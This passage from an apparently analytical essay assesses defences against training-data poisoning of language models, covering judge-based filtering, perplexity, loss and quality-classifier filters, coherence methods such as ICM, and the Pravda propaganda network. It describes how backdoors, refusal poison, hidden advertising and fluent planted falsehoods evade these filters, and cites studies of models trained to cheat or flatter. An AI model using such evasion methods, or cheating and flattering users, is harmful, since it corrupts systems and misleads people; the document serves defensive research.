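which never falls below *b*. With *b* = 10% and *q* = 80%, the first round removes 72% of the harmful documents. Young's formula with *p* = 72% gives the same first round but very different later ones:

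| Rounds | Harmful documents left, fresh errors each time | Harmful documents left, 10% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 10.03% |

The filter is likely to miss poison that reads like ordinary text. New errors in each round also remove more clean documents. If each round wrongly removes 5% of the remaining clean text, only about 60% is left after ten rounds.

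It is also unclear whether cleaner training data makes a model a better judge. Young suggests that harmful text would stand out as unfamiliar to a model that had read only clean text. Rathi and Radford's results partly support this. Their larger filtered models could distinguish medical from other text almost as well as unfiltered models, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford also cite earlier studies in which models that had seen less toxic text were worse at recognising it. Unfamiliarity may be enough to detect a missing subject, but it doesn't help detect poisoned text that resembles the rest of the corpus.

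Young's last formal claim is that filtering can remove only a limited amount of useful text. Let *H* be the harmful documents, *U* the useful ones and *B* those that are both. If a filter removes a share *S* of the harmful documents and keeps a share *K* of the useful ones, Young's bound is

*K* ≥ 1 − *S* · |*B*| / |*U*|

The bound is false as stated. Take 100 harmful documents and 1,000 useful ones, with 10 that are both, and remove just those 10. Then *S* is 10/100, or 0.1, and the bound promises that at least 1 − 0.1 × 10/1,000, or 99.9%, of the useful documents remain. The true figure is 990/1,000, or 99.0%. Young's proof considers the worst case, in which every removed document comes from *B*, but then multiplies by |*B*|/|*H*|, as though the removed documents were a typical sample of the harmful ones. For a filter that removes only harmful documents, the correct bound is

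*K* ≥ 1 − min(*S*|*H*|, |*B*|) / |*U*|

Real filters also remove useful documents that are not harmful, and *S* does not limit that loss. If a filter removed only 50 such documents from the example, *S* would be zero and Young's bound would imply no loss, even though 5% of the useful documents had been removed.

Young also describes a gentler version, which makes a document less likely to appear in training instead of deleting it. In each round, the model compares pairs of documents, and the algorithm multiplies each document's sampling probability by the share of comparisons it wins. The effect compounds over repeated rounds. If two documents start with equal probabilities, and one wins 60% of its comparisons in every round while the other wins 40%, the first is about 58 times as likely to appear after ten rounds. By then, the judge's preferences would have heavily skewed the corpus.

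A stronger argument for Young's proposal is that people can read the final corpus, which is much easier than interpreting the inside of a model. A random sample would reveal whether objectionable material is still common, but it would be a poor way to find rare poison. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, someone who reads 10,000 random documents has about a 0.25% chance of seeing any of them, and would still have to recognise the poison.

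Reviewing documents one at a time also misses harm that comes from combining them. In Young's example, a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial could each pass review, yet together help someone make a weapon. Young concedes that repeated filtering may make this problem worse, because it removes the obviously dangerous documents and leaves those that look harmless on their own.

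### How steady the judge is

Well-written principles are of little use if the judge applies them inconsistently. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each ordered from the least to the most desirable version of the same outcome. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed comparison statements, with 20 trials per pair. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one over the same comparison statement.

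Across 16 model configurations, this held for an average of 59.5% of the sequences, ranging from 10.1%, for a model without the training that produces a chat assistant, to 80.1%. The test is strict, since a single small dip makes a sequence fail. But when the models compared two versions from the same set directly, their choices matched the intended order 97.3% of the time. The inconsistency appeared when they compared those versions with something else. A filter with the same fault might keep the worse of two similar documents and remove the better one.

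The models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion, where only about 40% of sequences passed. For questions about life and species, 68% passed without written reasoning and 89% with it. Reasoning also improved consistency in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, by 17 to 33 percentage points, and had a larger effect than model size. However, it lowered the pass rate of one version of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues tested preferences between outcomes, not ratings of documents, so their percentages are not error rates for a filter. Their results do suggest that a moral filter would be least predictable on contested subjects.

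In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small models four dilemmas. For each dilemma, they wrote three differently framed questions under each of three moral theories, then compared the answers in pairs. The highest contradiction rate they report, 78%, is seven of nine pairs for one theory on one dilemma, whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia. Over all four dilemmas, the results in the paper's tables add up to contradictions in 9 of 36 pairs for duty-based ethics, 7 for utilitarianism and 3 for virtue ethics.

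Some of these contradictions are doubtful. In one example, the first question presents the lie as a breach of duty and the second presents telling the truth as needless harm. Both answers are hedged, but the researchers count them as contradictory because the answers' translations into formal logic do not fully match. The study gives better evidence that framing can sway small models than it does of how often they contradict themselves. This sensitivity still matters for a filter, because whoever writes a poisoned document also chooses its framing.

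Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested a judge against actual poison. They studied decentralised training, in which several participants generate answers to problems, share them and train their models on the shared answers. A dishonest participant can therefore poison everyone else's model. In one attack, the poisoned answers were correct solutions to maths problems with an irrelevant phrase added. In another, they contained a false equation. The researchers asked LLM judges of different sizes to decide which answers were correct and free of malicious content:

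| Judge | Accepted answers with irrelevant phrase | Accepted answers with false equation | Accepted honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no written reasoning | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
| 14 billion parameters, written reasoning | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| 7 billion parameters, written reasoning | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, written reasoning | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

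Asking the 14-billion-parameter judge to reason in writing raised its detection rate for the irrelevant phrase from 14% to 96.25%, but also raised the share of honest answers it rejected from 5% to 25.25%. The 32-billion-parameter judge accepted nearly all honest answers but missed 37% of those with the phrase, often because its reasoning did not mention that the phrase was irrelevant. The researchers suspect that larger models focus on the task and ignore unrelated additions.

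Although the 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge accepted few malicious answers, the honest models still picked up the false equation during the first 50 rounds of training and only later unlearned it. The judge also failed to stop a third attack, which used correct but needlessly long answers to make the models wordier and so more expensive to run. The researchers also tried letting the models in training judge the incoming answers themselves, which is similar to Young's proposal on a small scale. This worked poorly because the models got no feedback on which answers were malicious. None of the attackers tried to manipulate the judge, so one who did might do better.

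A judge that writes out its reasons also costs more per document than one that gives only a verdict. Chen and colleagues could not afford to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet over their whole corpus. For pretraining data, a developer could use a judge that gives reasons to label the sample used to train the small classifier. It is unknown how much of the judge's accuracy the classifier would retain, especially on oddities like the irrelevant phrase, which most of the judges often missed.

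## Filters based on fluency, loss and quality scores

Scoring a document's fluency takes much less work than scoring its morality. It requires no written principles or reasoning judge, because every language model already assigns a probability to each word it processes. Fluency scores are the simplest coherence criteria, and they test a document's wording rather than its content.

### Perplexity

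Perplexity combines into a single number the probabilities that a language model gives to each word, based on the words before it. (Real models use tokens, but whole words are easier to follow.) For a text of *n* words, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁))

This equals the *n*th root of 1 divided by the product of all the probabilities. Here is a five-word sentence with invented probabilities:

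| Word | The | nurse | washed | her | hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The product of the five word probabilities is 0.00001. Its inverse is 100,000, and the fifth root of that is 10, which is the sentence's perplexity. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing each word from ten equally likely ones. If the last word were "piano", with a probability of 0.000005, the perplexity would be 100. The original sentence has a perplexity of 10 whether or not the nurse washed her hands, because perplexity depends only on how predictable the words are to the model.

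Because perplexity is an average, a short oddity barely changes the score of a long text. The same substitution would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-word document only from 10 to about 10.1. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) describes a detector that slides a short window along the text, averages perplexity within it, and flags sudden jumps. The detector was 86.8% accurate on crudely inserted passages, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. It missed many more passages when the researchers blended them into the surrounding text.

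Perplexity filters work best against text that a computer has optimised for its effect on a model, regardless of whether it makes sense. *MIRAGE* (2025) compared several kinds of poisoned document, though these were designed for a chatbot's search tool to find, not for training. Strings from one well-known optimisation method had a median log-perplexity near 5, against about 1 for ordinary documents. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are roughly 150 and 3, so a filter could easily separate the two. The paper's own fluent poison had a log-perplexity of about 1, like the ordinary documents.

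### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier usually learns from two collections of documents. One is a reference set that the developer considers good, such as encyclopedia articles, and the other is ordinary web text. The classifier's score for a new document is its estimate of the probability that the document came from the reference set. If the collections are the same size, the ideal score is

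*s*(*d*) = *p*_ref(*d*) / (*p*_ref(*d*) + *p*_web(*d*))

where *p*_ref(*d*) and *p*_web(*d*) are the probabilities of finding such a document in each collection. An ideal classifier would mark down a false article, since encyclopedias contain relatively few of them. But a small classifier, like those in moral filters, relies mostly on vocabulary and style.

A standard quality classifier from NVIDIA marked every poisoned text in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) as low quality. The poison was meant to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained a model on it. It taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. Bouaziz and colleagues made the poison by searching for strings of tokens that would change a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret itself, and the resulting strings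 were gibberish.

The classifier's 100% detection rate came from an easy test, because Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to make the text look natural. They also don't report how much clean text the classifier marked as low quality.

Their perplexity figures are harder to interpret. The poison averaged 8.6 and never scored below 6.2, so they conclude that a perplexity filter would also remove it. But they give no figure for ordinary text, and 8.6 would be unremarkable for it. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 14.1 for harmless answers in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, using a different scoring model. Gibberish should score far higher. Perhaps 8.6 is a logarithm, in which case the perplexity would be about 5,400 and the conclusion would make sense.

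Changing a document's style can also change a classifier's output, even when the content stays the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to resemble Wikipedia articles. About 7% of them then passed the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages, when they would otherwise have been rejected. Simpler rules can be even more sensitive to form. Zhang and colleagues tested the output of a crawler tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. A trivial change of punctuation raised the share that survived curation from 16.4% to 91.9%.

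Developers can also judge a dataset as a whole, adopting it if training on it improves a model's benchmark scores. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built poisoned datasets that pass this test. In all 30 combinations of task, model and attack scenario, benchmark scores rose and the attack success rate was at least 82%. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 worked solutions, ten of them poisoned, recommended a particular privacy service in 69% of its answers about online privacy, while its score on a maths benchmark rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. A poisoned dataset can still improve a model's scores because the clean examples teach the model something.

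### Training loss

The average loss per word is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average, so the sentence about the nurse has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. A perplexity filter usually scores examples with an outside model, whereas a loss-based filter uses one that has already trained briefly on the suspect data. The defender measures how badly this model predicts the answer in each example, removes the examples with the highest loss and trains a new model on the rest. The defender expects an answer at odds with the other data to take longer to learn.

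*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of loss-based filtering on a 3-billion-parameter model. The 100 poisoned examples were negative texts that mentioned James Bond but carried the label "positive". Without a defence, the poisoned model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts about Bond. After two passes over the data, dropping the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half the poisoned ones. Retraining on the rest cut the misclassification rate to 35.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.0%.

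The timing mattered a great deal:

| Passes over the data before scoring | Share of all examples removed to catch half the poison |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 53.2% |

Before any training, many clean examples also had a high loss. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and the filter did slightly worse than deleting examples at random. Stopping training after two passes protected the model better than filtering, with an attack success rate of 21.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 4.5%.

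Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested the filter on a different kind of poison, which taught models to refuse harmless requests about a chosen subject, such as the Democratic Party, while still answering those about other subjects. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, no better than discarding half at random.

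Their explanation is that the model already knew how to refuse. Developers train chat models to turn down harmful requests, so this poison only had to extend a familiar response to a new subject. Al Mamun and colleagues support the idea with a calculation of how far training must shift a model's output probabilities. To raise the probability of some behaviour from *p* to *α*, the shift must be at least

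*α* ln(*α*/*p*) + (1 − *α*) ln((1 − *α*)/(1 − *p*))

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses a certain request 1% of the time. Raising this to 90% requires a shift of 3.8. Raising an unfamiliar kind of answer from one in a million to 90% requires a shift of 12.1, and more if the new answers must follow a particular pattern. In a separate experiment, training a model to refuse 100 prompts required smaller changes to the model than training it to give unfamiliar answers to them. Any other behaviour that a model already produces readily should likewise be easy to teach and hard to detect by its loss.

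However, the filter may have failed because Al Mamun and colleagues scored the examples after six passes over the data. Wan and colleagues had found that the filter fails after six passes even when the poison has nothing to do with refusal. A test after two passes would have helped to show whether the number of passes was the cause, but Al Mamun and colleagues report none.

Scoring examples by loss after two passes can also fail. Wu and colleagues tested this on three poisoned datasets, one of which taught models to label any tweet about AI as negative. They report AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The loss filter's results were 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000, so the poisoned examples nearly always had a lower loss than the clean ones, probably because a fixed rule about AI is easier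 to learn than the sentiment of thousands of different tweets. A filter that removed the highest-loss examples first would have deleted almost all the clean data before it reached the poison.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction, by removing the examples with the lowest loss, might help. This would have worked extremely well on their data, but it would have failed against the mislabelled Bond texts, and a defender does not know in advance which kind of poison is present. Removing the examples with the highest and lowest loss might catch both kinds, but it would also discard more clean data.

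### Fluent poison

Perplexity and loss measure how poorly a model predicts a text, and most quality classifiers measure how closely the text resembles approved examples. All of them can catch odd text, but a fluent document with a bad message may not be odd. An attacker can now use a language model to write the poisoned text. These models tend to produce likely words, so their output often has lower perplexity than human writing.

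Several teams have measured this. Chaudhari and colleagues had a model write answers containing hidden advertising for a fictitious company. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of the questions and tweets in their poisoned examples. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) covers passages planted for a chatbot's search tool, which made its answers less useful. The first and last rows below are means and the others are medians. The scoring models differed between studies, so only the figures within a row are comparable:

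| Material | Source | Perplexity, poisoned | Perplexity, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with hidden advertising | Chaudhari and colleagues | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| Exam questions | Wu and colleagues | 20.7 | 24.7 |
| Tweets | Wu and colleagues | 59.0 | 233.1 |
| Open-ended questions | Wu and colleagues | 34.8 | 92.4 |
| Passages for a search tool | *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | 12.2 | 29.0 |

In every row, the poison is less surprising than the clean text. When Wu and colleagues allowed up to 5% false alarms, the filter detected 2.8% of the poisoned exam questions and none of the other poison. In *Thought-Transfer*, a threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned solutions also removed 18% of the clean ones.

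Two of these tests put the filter at a disadvantage. Chaudhari and colleagues used the same model, Gemma2-27B, to write and score the biased answers, which would tend to lower their perplexity. Wu and colleagues scored only the inputs, although the fault was in the answers. Scoring the answers as well might have worked better, but their loss results, which did cover the answers, give little reason to expect it.

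Rewriting training data has much the same limits as filtering it. Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before training on it, which smooths out odd wording. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the effective part of unnatural poison, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. When Wu and colleagues had three models paraphrase examples poisoned with backdoor triggers, triggers made of rare tokens disappeared entirely, but a trigger that consisted of a topic survived in at least 99.58% of cases.

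### What else is surprising

Plenty of harmless text also has high perplexity. Poets choose unlikely words on purpose, code follows different patterns from prose, and a model trained mostly on English will assign low probabilities to ordinary sentences in Welsh or Yoruba. Both perplexity filters and quality classifiers can also penalize text in a dialect.

In the table, the median clean tweet had a perplexity of 233 and the median clean exam question about 25 under the same scoring model. Removing everything above 200 from a mix of Wu and colleagues' three datasets would discard at least half of the clean tweets and keep at least half of the poison from each dataset. In one collection in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, the clean passages had a mean perplexity of 29 with a standard deviation of 101, while the standard deviation for the poisoned passages was 2.1. The filter's AUROC on that collection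 was 0.548, barely better than guessing.

Setting a separate threshold for each kind of text would stop a filter from removing tweets simply because they are tweets, but when Wu and colleagues ranked each dataset separately, the filter still caught almost nothing. Separate thresholds also require enough clean text of each kind to establish what is normal, which is hardest for rare languages. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* found that reversing the filter to remove the most predictable text would penalise the most reliable clean passages in a financial collection.

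A very lenient threshold is easier to justify because it would remove only the most garbled text, including most machine-optimised strings, and lose little ordinary prose. It could also force an attacker to find a way to plant behaviours such as Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor using fluent text.

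## Filters that look for agreement with other texts

A stronger coherence criterion than fluency compares what a document claims with what other documents claim. Someone who invents a battle has to reckon with all the letters, maps and casualty lists that don't mention it. The argument for such a filter has three premises:

1. True statements fit together, because they describe the same world.
2. False statements clash with the true ones, and usually with one another.
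3. A language model trained on enough text can measure how well a document fits.

If all three hold, a filter can find planted falsehoods without anyone telling it which facts are right.

### Honest documents disagree

The first premise is logically sound, since two true statements cannot contradict each other. But a filter compares documents, and even those written in good faith contain mistakes, outdated claims and partisan views. Older astronomy books, for example, count Pluto as a planet and newer ones don't. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophy paper on whether norms of coherence apply to language models, describes their training data as generally incoherent. Even an unpoisoned corpus therefore contains many conflicts, and the filter has to distinguish planted conflicts from ordinary ones.

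Some of the documents that agree least with other texts are among the most valuable. In the early 1980s, a paper arguing that bacteria cause stomach ulcers contradicted most of the medical literature but was right. A coherence filter would have treated it much like a hoax.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides the best test of the second premise. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, and measured which solution the models favoured. In one condition the errors were random, such as simplifying 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In the other, every wrong solution of a given type followed the same false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*.

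The measure is the right answer's share of the probability, counting every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

share = *p*(right) / (*p*(right) + Σ *p*(wrongₖ))

A model that merely copies the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. The score must add up the probabilities of all the wrong answers because random errors split the probability among many of them. If a model gives 50% to the right answer and 10% to each of five wrong ones, the right answer is five times as likely as any single wrong one, although right and wrong answers are equally likely overall. In Krestnikov's largest main model, which had 86 million parameters, the right answer scored 77.6% against a single wrong answer and 59.0% against all the wrong answers combined.

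The last three rows below come from a separate experiment with larger models and a slightly different design:

| Errors in the training data | Model size (parameters) | Right answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 86 million | 59.0% |
| One consistent false rule | 3.5 to 86 million | 43.5–48.8% |
| Random | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 49.3–50.7% |
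| Predictable from one digit in the problem | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 43.1–44.7% |

The models modestly preferred the truth to random errors but did not prefer it to a consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes the smaller models' scores of just below 50% to the false answers being slightly shorter, so those scores do not mean that the models preferred the falsehood. On the main corpus, models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth even over random errors, but a model that has not yet learned the maths also scores low on this measure.

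In the last row, a model could learn to predict from one digit of the problem which wrong answer the corpus would give. The right answer then had less than half the probability but still outweighed that wrong answer, by 65% to 35% in a model with 474 million parameters. Krestnikov could not determine whether the models had moved towards the false system or had only become less sure of the right answer.

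The exception was an experiment with a differently constructed false rule, in which models gave the right answer 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and somewhat more at smaller sizes. Why they favoured the right answer over this rule but not over the others is unexplained. The paper's title refers to the idea that models favour truth because it compresses better, but two experiments designed to detect this mechanism did not find it, and Krestnikov now treats compression only as motivation.

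Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by swapping details such as names, places and dates. When each true name was always replaced with the same false one, models chose the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from a version with random swaps, because there are too many possible false paragraphs to count. The models therefore failed to filter out consistent falsehoods in real prose, as in maths.

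Another result gives the coherence argument some support. When Krestnikov added checks that linked the falsely solved problems to other areas of maths, models of 3.5 million parameters chose the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. At 86 million parameters the rate rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. Pairwise comparisons can overstate a model's preference for true answers, and Krestnikov did not repeat these with the summed measure. Still, a lie may be easier to detect when it has consequences that other documents record. Many useful lies have few such consequences, since very little else in a corpus depends on, for example, whether a minor politician once took a bribe.

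These experiments measured what models learn and did not test filters, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. But a filter that scored documents with such a model would have the same weakness. It would be most likely to catch scattered falsehoods, such as those in O'Brien and colleagues' separately written biology papers, which failed to teach a false belief anyway. Falsehoods from authors who had agreed on their story would be much harder to catch.

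### Measuring fit

The third premise requires a way to measure agreement. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) describes a simple one. A language model generates documents related to a starting document, estimates the probability that each is true, and searches for the most probable logically consistent way to label them true or false. In the paper's example, the claim that Emperor Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan contradicts the claim that he was the last Japanese emperor. If the model gives the first claim a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.4, accepting only the first scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Rejecting both scores 0.06, and accepting only the second scores 0.04, so the method rejects the second claim. The contradiction shows only that at least one claim is false, and the method relies on the model's own probability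 estimates to choose which to reject.

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) applies the idea to a whole dataset. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed it to label training examples without human help, not to catch poison. Each example *x*ᵢ is a claim, and the algorithm gives it a label *y*ᵢ, true or false. It looks for the set of labels *D* with the highest score

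*U*(*D*) = *α* Σᵢ ln *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − *I*(*D*)

The sum measures how well the labels predict one another, according to the model. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the other labels.
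3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent ways to label the two examples and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if *U* has risen. If *U* has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability exp(Δ/*T*), where *T* shrinks during the search so that the algorithm accepts fewer bad changes.
5. Go back to step 2.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a programming test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. Here are three ways to label them, with invented probabilities and *α* = 50, the value the researchers start from:

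| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. With these numbers, the absurd third row has the best score, because the penalty for contradictions is small compared with *α*. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so step 3 repairs them directly.

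The second row is a mirror image of the first and just as consistent. It scores worse only because the model already associates honesty with harmlessness. Coherence narrows the choice to a few systems of belief, and the model's earlier training determines which of them scores best. If poisoned text had changed that training enough, the same algorithm could select the mirror image.

ICM works very well on questions where the model's existing ideas are sound. On a test of common misconceptions, a model fine-tuned on ICM's labels was 90.9% accurate, against 92.0% for one fine-tuned on the correct labels. For checking maths solutions, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected them. But the method failed completely when Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention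 the sun, because agreement among the labels could not lead the model to a standard it did not already have.

A filter needs labels that track truth rather than some other pattern that also divides the documents neatly. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this family, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute, on statements from a fact-checking site. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning, which was the more conspicuous difference, although the task was to sort them by factual correctness. The methods also performed worse when the training examples were nearly all of one kind, such as 99% safe computer commands and 1% malicious ones, and poison usually makes up much less than 1% of the training data.

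ICM is also hard to scale to a pretraining corpus, which can have billions of documents. It judges each label in light of the others, which takes a lot of compute even in studies with a few thousand short claims.

### Agreement about morals

The same algorithm can supply a moral criterion without written principles. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", using four models not trained as assistants. Its labels matched crowdsourced human judgements at least 81% of the time for every model. On a second benchmark, one of the models, Mistral, improved from 67% to 96% accuracy on everyday morality but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of how pleasant two situations are.

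Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether the models affirm basic rights equally for 213 social identities. ICM's labels failed this test in 4.1% of cases, compared with about 12% for the same models without ICM and 10% for their chatbot versions. The gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

These are good results for a method without human labels, but they measure agreement with the people who wrote the benchmarks. For the second benchmark, those people were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. ICM recovered a common moral outlook because the models had absorbed it from their training text, so it offers no independent check on that text.

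Making a model more consistent can even strengthen its faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models specific faults by fine-tuning them on bad examples, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. ICM was not one of the seven. Five of the methods have the model generate its own training examples, and with these the outcome depended on the fault:

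| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples | 72% |
| Cheating to score well on tasks | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user survives selection for consistency because it is a coherent habit. The flattering answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, whereas the cheating took many forms. In a control experiment, they trained each model on its own answers without selecting for consistency. Cheating still fell, but agreement with wrong answers did not rise, so the selection seems to have caused the rise seen when it was used. That rise occurred mainly in models without assistant training, averaging 19.8 percentage points in the Llama models they compared. The versions with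 assistant training barely changed.

This was a study of training on a model's own output, so its percentages don't apply to a filter on web documents. But the pattern is similar to Krestnikov's, in that pressure towards consistency tends to remove faults that vary and to spare or strengthen stable ones.

### When most documents share the lie

Suppose 60 of 100 documents on a subject tell the same false story, while the other 40 are honest and agree with each other. A filter scores each document by the share of the other 99 that agree with it and keeps those with the highest score. Each false document agrees with 59 others and scores 60%, while each honest one agrees with 39 others and scores 39%. The filter therefore keeps all the false documents and removes all the honest ones, for a detection rate of 0% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. This reduces the true share of the model's training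 data on the subject from 40% to zero.

Numbers alone do not decide the outcome:

| False documents | Honest documents | Score, false | Best score, honest | What the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, one story | 40, one account | 60% | 39% | The false story |
| 60, six stories of ten each | 40, one account | 9% | 39% | The honest account |
| 60, all different | 40, one account | 0% | 39% | The honest account |
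| 30, one story | 70, in groups of 25, 25 and 20 | 29% | 24% | The false story |

In the last row, a lie in fewer than a third of the documents gets the most agreement because honest writers disagree among themselves. An attacker also only has to outnumber the honest documents on the chosen subject, not those in the whole corpus. For an obscure subject, a few dozen pages might be enough.

Training on the unfiltered documents would not be safe either. When 60% of the solutions followed one false rule, Krestnikov's smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, it preferred the false answer in 90% of pairs. Scattered errors misled the models much less. With four different random errors for every right answer, the 86-million-parameter model still assigned 36% of the probability to the right answer, well above the 20% that frequency alone would predict.

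The filter in the example also treats every document as independent evidence. Suppose an independent report is *L* times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Then *n* such reports multiply the odds in favour of the claim by *L*ⁿ. With *L* = 2, ten independent reports multiply the odds by 1,024, but one report and nine copies of it multiply them only by 2. Agreement is strong evidence when the writers did not copy from each other or from a common source, and the text alone often doesn't show whether they did.

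### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages, is a real collection of agreeing text on this scale. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual European model, reports that the network has over 190 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, though others have counted about 150 sites. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, argued that the network aimed to influence chatbots more than human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

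According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network writes nothing original and instead republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* notes that the sites nonetheless look independent of one another. A filter that counted them as 150 independent sources would make the mistake with copies described above. Removing near-duplicates should help with word-for-word copies in one language, but translations and rewritten versions are harder to match.

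The network's influence on chatbots is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. The researchers put their own 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly, from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details the mainstream press had not covered. The researchers call such gaps "data voids" and consider them a better explanation than deliberate grooming.

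Later studies reached different results. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. But *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) found that two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers on contested subjects. That study deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

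The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. Chatbots seem fairly resistant on well-covered subjects but weak on those where propagandists have written almost everything. A coherence filter would be weak there too, because nearly all the documents in a data void agree. None of these studies shows that the network changed a model through its training data. Many of the chatbots search the web as they answer, and the Global Disinformation Index blames the pages they retrieve.

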